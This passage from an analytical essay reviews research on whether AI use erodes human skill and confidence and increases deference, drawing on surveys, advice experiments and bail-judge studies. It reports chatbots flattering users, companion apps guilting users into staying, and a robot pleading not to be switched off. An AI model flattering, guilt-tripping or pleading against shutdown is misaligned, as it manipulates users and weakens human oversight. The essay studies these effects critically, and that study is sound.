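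Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* goes too far when it describes the workers as having become more confident about using AI, because a survey that questions people only once can't measure change. Hank Lee is more careful in the same article, where he calls it "plausible that high confidence in AI could lead to lower perceived effort". The effort is "perceived" because the workers reported how hard they thought they had been thinking, and a person who has stopped checking may not be the best judge of that.

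Surveys of students have the same limits. Petrova (2026), in *How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students' ability to learn*, reports on a survey that linked uncritical reliance on AI answers to lower academic self-confidence and less motivation. Despite the headline, students who already doubted themselves may have been more inclined to accept a ready-made answer. That would support premise 4, but not the claim that AI had taken away their confidence.

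*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking. Contrary to the idea that lost confidence leads to deference, this pattern was stronger among students with high computer self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability with computers), which surprised the researchers. Previous experience with generative AI did not protect students either.

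Confidence with computers is different from confidence in a subject such as chemistry, which may explain why the confident students did not fare better, even if self-confidence protects people from over-reliance. A student could be very sure she can get a good answer out of a chatbot and have little idea whether she could produce one herself. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that there may be a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine use weakens students' intellectual habits and this drives further over-reliance. Their survey is compatible with such a cycle, but it did not follow any student through it.

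### Young adults who feel dependent

The most direct descriptions of lost confidence come from *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), which is based on written answers collected in the summer of 2025 from 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed, somewhat or strongly, that they were dependent on chatbots. They typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the others typically used one several times a week.

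Some participants described experiences very like premises 1 and 2. A programmer said their coding skills had begun to atrophy because they now spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. Others described self-doubt. One wondered whether they had fewer skills than they thought and "just have false security from my chatbot usage". Another wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", and a third felt the need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. Participants who knew someone they considered dependent gave similar accounts, including one of a person who second-guessed themselves and used chatbots for extra security.

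These answers show that some people experience their chatbot use as the cycle predicts. But they don't show that anyone had lost skill, because Milton and colleagues did not test the participants' skills. The participant who felt helpless added that "logically" they knew they could learn new things without a chatbot, though a new problem felt much more intimidating without one. This person seems to have lost confidence without believing they had lost the underlying ability, which differs from the process in premise 3.

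People could lose more confidence than skill. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, argue that handing mental work to AI can impede the learning of skills and cause existing ones to decay, but they also consider whether basic cognitive abilities might be more resilient. Someone who struggles to write code after months of delegating it might conclude that she can no longer think for herself, when she has lost only some fluency in programming.

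The users who described themselves as dependent also agreed more strongly than the others that they used chatbots to improve their abilities. Perhaps they turned to chatbots because they already felt less able. Other people seem to have delegated for reasons unrelated to self-doubt. The programmer mentioned pressure to move faster, which made spending hours on a problem unaided seem like a poor use of time.

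It is also unclear how seriously to take people's descriptions of themselves as dependent on chatbots. When Milton and colleagues gave participants statements from existing scales of AI dependence, even those who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with them, including the statement that they relied too much on chatbots. The researchers conclude that the scales don't fit people's experience. That may be right, but some of these participants may have meant only that they use chatbots a lot and would miss them.

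### A retracted study of confidence

A much larger study once seemed to support premise 4. In April 2026, a journal of the American Psychological Association published a study of 1,923 adults doing work-like tasks with AI, by Sarah Baldeo, who runs an AI consulting firm. Baldeo reported that people who edited or rejected the AI's suggestions were more confident in their own reasoning. The association publicised the paper in a press release, and *Time* covered it.

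The journal has since retracted the paper because Baldeo refused to share her data with its editors, according to Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026). Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) reports that months earlier, researchers at the University of Bern had found results in the paper that "appear to be mathematically impossible" and a chart whose bars did not match their labels. Others found a reference to a paper that does not exist. Baldeo blamed the mismatch on a rendering error and supplied a different reference.

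In July her firm announced a revised manuscript with a narrower interpretation. ID Quotient Advisory Group's *Study Suggests That AI May Act as a "Cognitive Amplifier"* (2026) explains that the participants' consent and Canadian research-ethics rules prevent it from releasing individual records. Confidentiality can be an obstacle, but the doubts about the results can't be resolved unless others can examine the data, so the study should carry no weight. Its main claim could still be true, and someone could test it again with data that others can check. Even then, a correlation wouldn't show whether confidence leads people to reject more suggestions or rejecting suggestions makes them confident.

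### When AI makes people surer

The main objection to premise 3 is that people who work with AI often become more confident, even when they do worse. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, to separate the effect of having advice from the effect of having good advice.

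In *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), participants said they didn't know 44% of the time without AI, but only 3% of the time with it. With AI, their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence nearly doubled. It made little difference whether they had asked for the advice or the researchers had displayed it unprompted.

Accuracy was bound to fall, since anyone who followed the advice got the question wrong, so the drop doesn't show how people would do with an AI system that is usually right. The rise in confidence is more interesting, because participants could have treated the advice as a guess and remained unsure. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the advice less and admitted ignorance more often. They still admitted it much less often than people without AI. Professionals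 who face consequences for their mistakes might therefore be more careful than these volunteers, but probably less careful than they would be without the advice.

A commentary from the radio station WBUR (2026) describes another study, in which AI use evened out the usual differences in how well people judge their own performance and made everyone's judgment less accurate. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, also report that handing mental work to an AI makes people's confidence a poorer match for their accuracy. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge discusses a Wharton School study of "cognitive surrender", in which people took on the AI's confidence without checking its accuracy, even when the researchers had deliberately made its answers wrong.

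However, these experiments do not quite contradict premise 3, which concerns people's confidence in their unaided work. Someone can be very sure of an answer because a chatbot supplied it and still doubt that she could have found it herself. In Lee and Moray's terms, her trust in the system would have risen and her self-confidence fallen, and both changes would lead her to use the system more. An experiment that only measures how sure people are of the answer they have just given cannot detect the drop in self-confidence.

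Premise 3 would be weakened more if people credited themselves with what the system had done. The experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier suggests that this can happen, since people who had worked with a confident AI stayed more confident after it was gone. The participant in the chatbot survey who suspected a "false security" may have begun to notice the same effect in themselves.

### Flattering chatbots

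People can also become surer of themselves and more reliant on AI at the same time. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter users too much. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

They then ran two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which most human judges had thought they were in the wrong. Some read a chatbot response that took their side, and others read one that did not. On a seven-point scale, those who read the flattering response rated themselves about two points more in the right. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds, and those who got flattering responses rated themselves about one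 point more in the right than those who did not. In both experiments, the people who got flattery also rated the responses as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The participants in these experiments became more inclined to rely on a chatbot as they became surer that they were right. An increase in reliance is therefore not, by itself, a sign of self-doubt, although the simplest reading of the cycle is that people rely on AI because they doubt themselves. Lee and Moray's account can accommodate the finding, since trust in the chatbot and confidence in oneself can both rise, and reliance depends on which rises more.

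Being sure that you were right in a quarrel is very different from being sure that you can read a scan. The experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a less flattering one, so we can't tell from them how either compares with having no chatbot. Right after the conversation, participants said how willing they were to return, but nobody followed up to see whether they did. Because a flattering chatbot rarely contradicts its user, the participants also had few chances to defer to it.

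Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering responses less often mentioned the other person in the dispute and that person's point of view. This suggests that a chatbot can make people more certain by leaving out information that might have made them hesitate. An aid that shows a radiologist only a benign rating, not how close the case was, might have a similar effect without flattery.

### Known decline and unnoticed decline

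Losing skill could therefore make the radiologist defer more in two ways. She might know that she has got worse and stop trusting her own judgment, as in premises 3 and 4. Or she might not notice that she has got worse, and defer because she no longer recognizes the aid's mistakes.

The hospital could record the same number of overrides whether or not the radiologist has noticed her decline. Suppose that in January she doubts 100 of the aid's ratings and overrides 50, but by December she overrides only 20. If she knows about her decline, she may still doubt 100 ratings but act on only a fifth of those doubts. If she hasn't noticed it, she may doubt only 40 ratings and still act on half.

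A radiologist who knows that her skill has declined will probably override the AI only when she feels surest. If her certainty is any guide to her accuracy, a larger share of her overrides should be right than before. A radiologist who hasn't noticed her decline will be as willing as ever to act on her doubts, but those doubts will be less reliable, so more of her overrides should be mistakes.

These numbers are based on her seeing the aid's rating alongside the scan. If she had to write down her own reading first, a decline in skill that she hadn't noticed could lead her to override the aid more often. She would make more mistakes, many of them would conflict with a correct rating from the aid, and she would see no reason to change her reading. If she knew about the decline, she would still defer to the aid more often.

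To tell the two apart, a researcher could insert some wrong ratings into the aid's output, in an experiment with no patients at risk, and ask the radiologist after each scan whether she had any doubts. If she doubted the wrong ratings but accepted them anyway, her deference came from a lack of confidence or from something else that made it hard to object. If she accepted them without any doubts, she had failed to notice the errors. The researcher could also ask her to predict her score on an unaided test and then give her the test, to see whether she knew how much her skill had declined.

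### Which the evidence favours

The experiments fit unnoticed decline better. They repeatedly find that people with AI become surer than their accuracy justifies, and none finds that using AI makes people doubt themselves. Lee's fourth pasteurisation experiment may explain why a decline would go unnoticed. Operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. If the radiologist likewise monitors her aid less when she trusts it, she will see fewer of the cases in which they would have disagreed, and so have fewer chances to discover that her judgement has slipped.

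But the participants in the experiments on confidence had not lost any skill. They were people of ordinary ability who, usually within a single session, misjudged how well they had done with a new source of advice. A specialist who worked for years before using AI knows much better what she used to be able to do, and she may notice when the work gets harder. The dosimetrist in the study by Ehsan and colleagues, for example, reported becoming slower without the system.

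The self-reports fit known decline better, but partly because of the method. A survey can only collect accounts of decline from people who believe they have declined. Those who have declined without noticing will answer that they are fine, as will those who really are. The accounts in the study by Milton and colleagues therefore show that known decline, or at least the feeling of it, occurs in some people, but not that it is more common than unnoticed decline.

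For most people, AI use seems more likely to increase deference through a loss of skill they don't notice than through self-doubt. Self-doubt seems to play a larger part among people who already feel dependent on AI. This judgement combines studies of different people doing different tasks, and a single good longitudinal study could overturn it.

No study published by the autumn of 2026 seems to have measured skill, self-confidence and reliance repeatedly in the same people. The closest is a month-long study from the MIT Media Lab. MIT News reports that participants who relied on AI to verify facts became worse at detecting misinformation once their chatbots were taken away. This result is relevant to skill loss, but it doesn't show whether the participants lost confidence or deferred more as a result. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) identifies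 the lack of longitudinal studies as a large gap, especially for adults and professionals.

A study of this kind might also find that lost skill leads to lost confidence. The radiologist may not realize she is getting worse until she misses a cancer during the December week without the aid. Her self-confidence then drops, perhaps for good reason. If Lee and Moray are right and her trust in the aid is unchanged, she will delegate more when it comes back instead of returning to reading scans by herself.

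## Why it is harder to disagree with a system that seems to have a stake

Suppose the radiologist thinks the aid has wrongly rated a scan as benign, and she trusts her own judgement on it slightly more than the aid's. She might still sign it off as benign because she finds it unpleasant to object. People often feel this way about contradicting human advisers. Few junior doctors enjoy telling a consultant that he has misread a scan, and it is harder still if he has spent an hour on it or will look foolish in front of colleagues.

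A secondary premise of the cycle is that an AI system that appears to have something to lose can make disagreement uncomfortable, much as another person can. Good evidence shows that people feel this pressure from other people, and some evidence suggests that they feel it from machines. It is much less clear that the pressure from a machine is strong enough to stop someone from overriding it.

### Four kinds of apparent stake

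A radiologist who has the impression that the aid has something at stake will find it harder to disagree with, even if it doesn't. A few words on a screen might create that impression, even in somebody who knows how the software works. The apparent stake can take at least four forms, which differ in what a rejection seems to do to the aid.

Rejecting advice seems to cost the adviser money when the adviser stands to profit from it. With an AI system, the money usually goes to a company, not the system, as when a manufacturer earns a fee for every scan its aid clears. Rejecting advice can also seem to waste the work that went into it. When a chatbot's answer includes a statement that it carefully compared a scan with the patient's last six, replying that the answer is wrong feels slightly rude.

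When an adviser seems to have a reputation at stake, rejecting its advice can seem to mark it as incompetent or dishonest, especially if other people can see the rejection. A hospital might create this impression by displaying how often its doctors agree with the aid. Rejecting advice can also seem hurtful if the adviser appears to have feelings. If an aid wrote "I was really hoping we'd agree on this one," the radiologist might feel pressure to agree so as not to disappoint it.

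### Why people follow advice they distrust

Most of the relevant research on human advisers concerns conflicts of interest, in which an adviser gains if the client makes a particular choice. A common remedy is to require disclosure, so that the client can be suitably wary. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can make people more wary of advice yet more likely to follow it.

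The first experiment paired strangers, recruited from the public in Pittsburgh, as adviser and chooser. The chooser picked one of two dice games and won a prize that depended on the roll. Both people could see the list of prizes. Game A's were clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred them. But some advisers would get a turn at the dice only if the chooser picked game B, and most of these advisers recommended B.

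When these advisers did not disclose their incentive, 42% of choosers picked B, compared with 76% when they did. Among choosers whose adviser had recommended B, those who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about turning down the recommendation.

Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. Regulators intend a disclosure as a warning, but the chooser may take it as a request for a favour, which is awkward to refuse face to face. More valuable prizes didn't weaken the effect. In a second experiment, where the best prize was a $50 voucher, disclosure raised the share of choosers who picked B from 30% to 75%.

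Much of the pressure came from the adviser knowing about the refusal. In another experiment, all the choosers learned about the incentive, but in different ways. When the adviser disclosed it in person, 77% picked B. When the experimenters disclosed it and said the adviser knew they had done so, 60% picked B. When they said the adviser didn't know, 43% did. Choosers trusted the advice about equally in all three cases.

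Privacy had a similar effect. In another experiment, 71% of choosers picked B in front of an adviser who had disclosed the incentive. After the adviser left and the choosers could change their minds, only 41% still wanted B.

### Refusal as an accusation

The same three researchers later described a second source of pressure, insinuation anxiety. A patient might turn down a place in a clinical trial for many innocent reasons, such as being happy with her current drug. But if her doctor has just told her that he earns a fee for referring patients to the trial, she may worry he will take her refusal to mean she thinks he is corrupt.

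The panhandler effect comes from not wanting to seem unhelpful, and insinuation anxiety from not wanting to seem distrustful. Insinuation anxiety should therefore be strongest with advisers who are supposed to put the client first. People already assume a used-car dealer wants to make a sale, so a customer who declines isn't suggesting anything new about his motives.

The researchers tested the idea in four experiments. In the first three, participants imagined that they were patients and listened to a recording of a doctor's advice. The first had 112 participants, and the doctor told some of them that he would receive a referral fee. Those participants worried more that he would think they considered him biased, averaging 3.13 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.41 among those who heard no disclosure. They also reported less trust, at 3.68 compared with 4.02, but the two groups were about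 equally willing to follow his advice.

The second experiment, with 785 participants, found that the worry rose just as much when the law required the doctor to disclose his interest. It rose less when a receptionist handed the patient a sheet with the same information. In the third, with 485 university alumni, the doctor's career was at stake instead of money, because he needed more patients for a study he hoped to publish. This also made people more anxious about refusing, and how badly he needed the patients made little difference. A doctor who said he had nothing to gain caused less anxiety than one who didn't mention the subject.

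However, in the second and third experiments, disclosure made participants less willing to follow the advice. They felt more awkward about refusing, but their loss of trust seems to have outweighed this. That makes it harder to explain deference by insinuation anxiety, since a person can feel anxious about refusing and still refuse.

The researchers suspected that people underestimate how uncomfortable refusing would be when they only imagine it. So they ran the fourth experiment face to face, with 253 passengers on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man in business-casual clothes offered each passenger $5 to fill in a survey, then let them swap the money for a lottery ticket worth $4.72 on average. When he recommended the lottery without mentioning a bonus, 20% took it. When he said before recommending it that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% took it.

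This is the best evidence that revealing a stake can increase compliance with someone who appears to be a professional. It is weaker evidence for insinuation anxiety, because the increase was small and not quite statistically significant. The effect on choices appeared only among women. Of the women who heard the disclosure, 47% took the lottery, compared with 15% of those who heard only the recommendation. Women also felt more pressure to help the man, so the panhandler effect may explain part of the result.

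Disclosure may have little effect in actual medical care. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a study by Rose and colleagues (2019), in which telling patients about their doctors' financial ties to industry made them more aware of those ties but did not change their stated trust or their likelihood of attending an appointment. Attending an appointment is different from rejecting a recommendation, though, so the study provides little evidence of how patients felt during the appointment.

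People can also comply more out of trust rather than discomfort. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, points out that people can take a disclosed interest as a mark of expertise. A patient might assume that a doctor paid by a drug company must know a lot about the drug, and follow his advice because she trusts it more.

### Robots that object

The experiments on human advisers involved a person, real or imagined, who might mind being refused. People sometimes behave as if a computer might mind too, though most would say it doesn't mind anything. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, review evidence that people apply social rules to machines. For example, experiments by Clifford Nass and his colleagues in the 1990s found that people are polite when they give feedback directly to a computer.

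Horstmann and colleagues also describe a 2007 study by Christoph Bartneck and others, in which people played a cooperative game with a robot and then had to switch it off. They hesitated three times as long if the robot had made agreeable or intelligent suggestions during the game. This is suggestive because the robot had acted as a kind of adviser, but switching off a robot whose suggestions they had liked is different from rejecting a suggestion.

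Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. Afterwards, a voice over a loudspeaker told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then begged 43 of them to leave it on and said it was scared.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they had felt sorry for it and six said they hadn't wanted to act against its will. Those who heard the objection and tried to switch the robot off anyway took an average of 10 seconds to do so, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who heard none.

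The delay is harder to interpret than the decision to leave the robot on. The robot had been sociable with about half of the participants, telling jokes and sharing its tastes, and businesslike with the rest. People took 14.4 seconds to switch off a businesslike robot that objected, but only 6.2 seconds to switch off a sociable one that objected. If they had hesitated because they cared about the robot's feelings, the sociable one should have delayed them longer. People liked the sociable robot better and felt more stress afterwards, but how much they liked the robot did not explain how long they hesitated.

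Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's sudden outburst confused people, who needed time to make sense of it. If so, the longest delays were partly due to surprise, which would wear off in someone who uses the same system every day.

The participants also lost nothing by leaving the robot on, so even a little sympathy, or curiosity about what it would do next, could be enough to stop them from switching it off. The radiologist, however, has a strong reason to override a wrong rating. People also seem able to feel sorry for a machine and still mistreat it when someone in authority tells them to. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which all the participants gave a robot the highest electric shock, despite visible discomfort and compassion for it. In the comparable experiment with a human victim, 40% gave the highest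 shock.

### Companion apps that plead

Companion apps are commercial products offering friendship or romance with a chatbot that seems to have feelings. Some users treat leaving the chatbot as a social act. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined three sets of chatbot conversations and found that between 12% and 23% contained a farewell. Among longer conversations, the share could exceed half.

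De Freitas and colleagues had a language model pose as a user of commercial apps, chat briefly and say goodbye. The apps answered 37% of the 1,200 farewells with an emotionally manipulative message. Some messages tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The researchers then tried these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats and found that they increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

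De Freitas and colleagues attribute this effect to curiosity and to anger at having one's freedom restricted. If people had stayed to avoid hurting the chatbot, sympathy or guilt should have caused the effect instead, so it isn't good evidence that people find it hard to disappoint a machine. Someone who stays to hear a secret isn't deferring to the chatbot's judgement, and someone who is angry with it may be staying to argue.

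The tactics also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot's language was coercive or needy. An AI aid that pleaded with the radiologist to accept its ratings might hold her attention for longer but still fail to persuade her.

### Reasons to expect less pressure from AI

People can often refuse an AI system's advice in private. Someone who asks a chatbot which phone to buy can buy a different one without telling the chatbot. In the dice experiments, this kind of privacy removed much of the pressure. The radiologist has less privacy because she has to enter her override into the aid's own software, perhaps with a reason. But she may worry mainly about the people who will read it. If so, she would feel the same about overriding a system that seemed to have no stake.

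A person may also prefer to consult an AI system because she doesn't expect it to judge her. The radiologist might ask a chatbot a basic question that she would be embarrassed to ask a colleague, and might find it just as easy to tell the chatbot it is wrong. Researchers at Georgia Tech have reported that people like personable agents better but comply more with robotic ones. If that also holds when people decide whether to override an aid, they might find it easier to contradict the more it seems like a person.

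*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), from the University of Bayreuth, is the closest thing to a test of a disclosed interest. It describes an online experiment in which people chose between two funds that tracked the same invented stock index. Because of the fees, one fund paid out more however the index moved, but it took some thought to see which. A chatbot then promoted one of the funds, chosen at random.

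Some participants believed they were using a neutral AI adviser. Others learned that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. A third group got advice by chat from a human participant, who earned a commission if they chose the promoted fund. Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The table gives the share who chose it in the other groups.

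| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot strongly influenced people's choices, and disclosing the bank's interest did not significantly change that influence. Greubel and colleagues had expected the disclosure to make people more sceptical, but it didn't. There is also no sign that it made the chatbot harder to refuse. The margin of error was about eight percentage points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Lower trust and greater pressure could also have cancelled each other out, as they may have done in the first experiment with the recorded doctor. But a simpler explanation is that few participants cared about the bank's bonus.

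The experiment is an imperfect test of perceived stake, however, because the bonus went to the bank's representative and the chatbot itself had nothing to lose. Participants also didn't know which choice would trigger the bonus. They could guess it was the fund the chatbot recommended, but couldn't be sure that refusing would cost anyone anything.

The comparison with human advisers also can't show whether having a commission made their advice easier or harder to refuse, because all of them were on a real commission. They still influenced people less than the chatbot did, which Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute to the chatbot's more persuasive arguments.

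In another experiment, AI advice had no detectable effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who discussed the decision with an AI chatbot gave £25.80 on average, those who discussed it with another person gave £28.30, and those who got no advice gave £30.40. These differences could easily be due to chance. Yet people rated the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

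The chatbot endorsed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations and never challenged anyone outright, so people had little to refuse. It also had no apparent stake in the donation. For these reasons, the experiment doesn't show that people find it easy to refuse an AI system. It does show that people can think highly of an AI adviser without changing what they do, so a favourable opinion of a system is poor evidence of deference to it.

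### When discomfort stops an override

Whether discomfort stops an override depends on how much the radiologist expects to gain by objecting. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose she and the aid recommend different follow-up tests for a patient. Either test could settle the diagnosis, and a choice counts as right if it does, so the two chances of being right don't have to add up to one. She overrides the aid only if:

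(her chance of being right − the aid's chance of being right) × value at stake > cost of disagreeing

She estimates that her test has a 0.60 chance of settling the diagnosis and that the aid's has a 0.50 chance. A settled diagnosis is worth 100 to her, so the expected gain from overriding the aid is 10. If the discomfort of disagreeing amounts to 4 on the same scale, she overrides. A year later, her estimate for her own test has fallen to 0.53. The expected gain is now 3, which is less than the discomfort, so she defers even though she still thinks her test is the better choice.

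Without the discomfort, the same loss of self-confidence would not have changed her decision, because 0.53 is still more than 0.50. A perceived stake could therefore strengthen premise 4, the claim that lower self-confidence raises deference. In this example, though, the discomfort changes her decision only if she puts her own chance between 0.50 and 0.54. Even without it, she would defer below that range and override above it.

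If the diagnosis were worth 1,000 to her, the range would shrink to between 0.500 and 0.504. Discomfort should therefore matter most in close calls and minor decisions, unless it grows with the importance of the decision. That is plausible with human advisers, since it is more uncomfortable to tell a colleague that he has missed a cancer than that he has misspelt a name. It is less obvious that people would feel this way about software.

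The formula may also explain why disclosing a stake raised compliance in some experiments and lowered it in others. Suppose the radiologist, with her own chance still at 0.53, learns that the aid's manufacturer earns a fee whenever a doctor orders the test it recommends. She might lower her estimate of the aid's chance from 0.50 to 0.45. Her gain from overriding is then 8, and she overrides despite the discomfort. Apparent effort or hurt feelings would give her less reason to suspect biased advice. They might therefore prevent more overrides than an obvious financial interest, although none of the experiments compares them.

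The experiments give a rough idea of how much people will give up to avoid disagreeing. In the second dice experiment, a roll in game A was worth about $5 more on average than a roll in game B. If choosers valued the vouchers at face value, those who picked B only because of the disclosure were willing to give up that $5 to avoid refusing. On the ferry, people who took the lottery gave up only 28 cents on average. The people who left the robot on gave up nothing, so that experiment suggests that some people are reluctant to refuse a machine's plea, but it doesn't show that they would give up anything of value to avoid refusing.

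The radiologist may also hesitate to override the aid for reasons unrelated to its apparent stake. She may have to fill in a form each time, or may fear that her hospital will blame her if she is wrong. These deterrents enter the formula in the same way, and they would discourage her from overriding even an aid that displayed only a number. A hospital with few overrides therefore can't conclude that its doctors are deferring to the aid because it seems to have a stake.

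Discomfort matters only if someone disagrees with the aid. Most people who lose skill probably don't notice the loss. If so, they will often have no objection to suppress, and the system's apparent stake will play a smaller part in the cycle.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments varied how much an AI adviser seemed to have at stake and then counted how often people overrode it. The claim that a perceived stake reduces overrides is therefore an inference from evidence that people comply with human advisers whose interests they know about, and that some people respond to a machine's apparent feelings. The inference is reasonable, but it could be wrong if people's sympathy for a machine disappears as soon as acting on it would disadvantage them.

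A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Radiologists would record their own readings of archived scans, so that no patient was at risk, and then see ratings from an aid that was sometimes wrong. The ratings would be the same for everyone, but the radiologists would be randomly split into three groups. One group would see only the rating, another would see it with a note on how much work had gone into it, and the third would see it with a note that the aid hoped they would agree. The researchers would count how often the radiologists in each group kept to their own reading when it conflicted with the aid's.

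The researchers would also have to ask the radiologists how accurate they thought the aid was, because a chatty aid might seem more or less competent than a terse one. Half of each group could enter their final decision where the aid would respond to it, and the other half could use a separate form that the aid never received. If people feel the same pressure from an AI system as from a human adviser, the aid's wording should reduce overrides more when the aid would respond to the decision.

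## When deferring more is reasonable and when it is a mistake

Growing deference can be reasonable. If the aid improves every year and the radiologist doesn't, she should probably accept more of its ratings each year. Few people would tell an accountant to trust her own long division over a calculator, even if years of using a calculator have made her slow at dividing by hand.

### The case for deferring more

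Someone who sees nothing wrong with growing deference could argue from four premises:

- Premise A: The system is more accurate than the person at the task, and its lead is growing.
- Premise B: The person has good grounds for believing this.
- Premise C: When the two disagree, someone who wants the right answer should side with whichever is more accurate.
- Premise D: The person's skill is valuable only for the right answers it produces.

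If all four are true, the person should defer more as the system improves, and it doesn't matter if her skill fades. All four are close to true of calculators. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez worry about what AI does to human autonomy in *Autonomy by Design* (2025), but they accept much the same argument about programming. They think a programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if she writes better code with an AI assistant than she used to write without one.

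Premise A is true of only some tasks. Premise C fails if the less accurate party can tell when the other is wrong. Suppose the aid sorts 100 scans into benign and suspicious and gets 90 right, while the radiologist would get 80 right by herself. If they disagree on 20 scans, the aid is right on 15 of them and she is right on five.

If she always defers, they get 90 right. If she overrides the aid on eight of the 20 disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right on two of them on average, and the total falls to 86. But if her eight overrides include all five of the aid's mistakes, the total rises to 92. Her own judgment is less accurate than the aid's in both cases. Her overrides help if she is right on more than half of them.

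### Whether overrides improve decisions

Some of the best evidence comes from bail hearings, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers developed new statistical methods to estimate how accurate the overrides were. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

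*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* also reports that the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, suggests a possible reason. In a sample of 62 judges, extra information about the cases improved a statistical model's predictions of what judges who outperformed the algorithm would decide, but worsened its predictions for judges who underperformed. The better judges seem to have picked out the facts that mattered, although the sample is small.

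All these judges worked in one US city, and *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, dates the earliest decisions to October 2016. These decisions may not show how people would compare with a newer system. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who worked with an algorithm, found suggestive but not confirmatory evidence that the advisers' discretion improved students' results.

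People may also choose the wrong recommendations to override. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Monitors who do this provide little protection, even if they intervene often.

None of these studies measured whether anyone had lost skill. They do show that a hospital or court should not treat frequent overrides as a sign of healthy independence. More deference would have made most of the bail judges more accurate, though it would have made the best of them less so.

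### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers have also argued about when to defer to human experts. Joseph Raz developed the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons, and Linda Zagzebski extended it from politics to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at the light. She knows she is in a hurry, but she doesn't count that as a reason to drive on.

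Raz's main argument closely resembles the arithmetic above. Suppose someone forms her own opinion first and then gives the authority's opinion some extra weight. She makes mistakes at the authority's rate when she agrees with it and at her own higher rate when she still disagrees, so she would do better to follow the authority every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and subjects predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green only 75% of the time and do worse.

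Lackey thinks people should weigh an expert's word as evidence, along with everything else they know. Someone who follows an authority except when she knows it is wrong will do better than someone who always follows it. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, and replies that such an order may give the patient reason to stop believing that the doctor is an authority. But the patient can see that the order is absurd only by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, and Lackey points out that in doing so she is weighing the doctor's word against other evidence.

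Lackey seems right about this, but her exception helps only people who can tell when it applies. Raz's argument assumes that the person has no other relevant information. A bail judge whose overrides are no better than random is in nearly the same position, because he has other information but doesn't use it well.

The two views can be similar in practice. Hexsel defends a limited version of Raz and Zagzebski's position, which allows rational disagreement with an authority in a narrow range of cases. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) argues that whether to treat an expert as an authority or an adviser depends on the circumstances.

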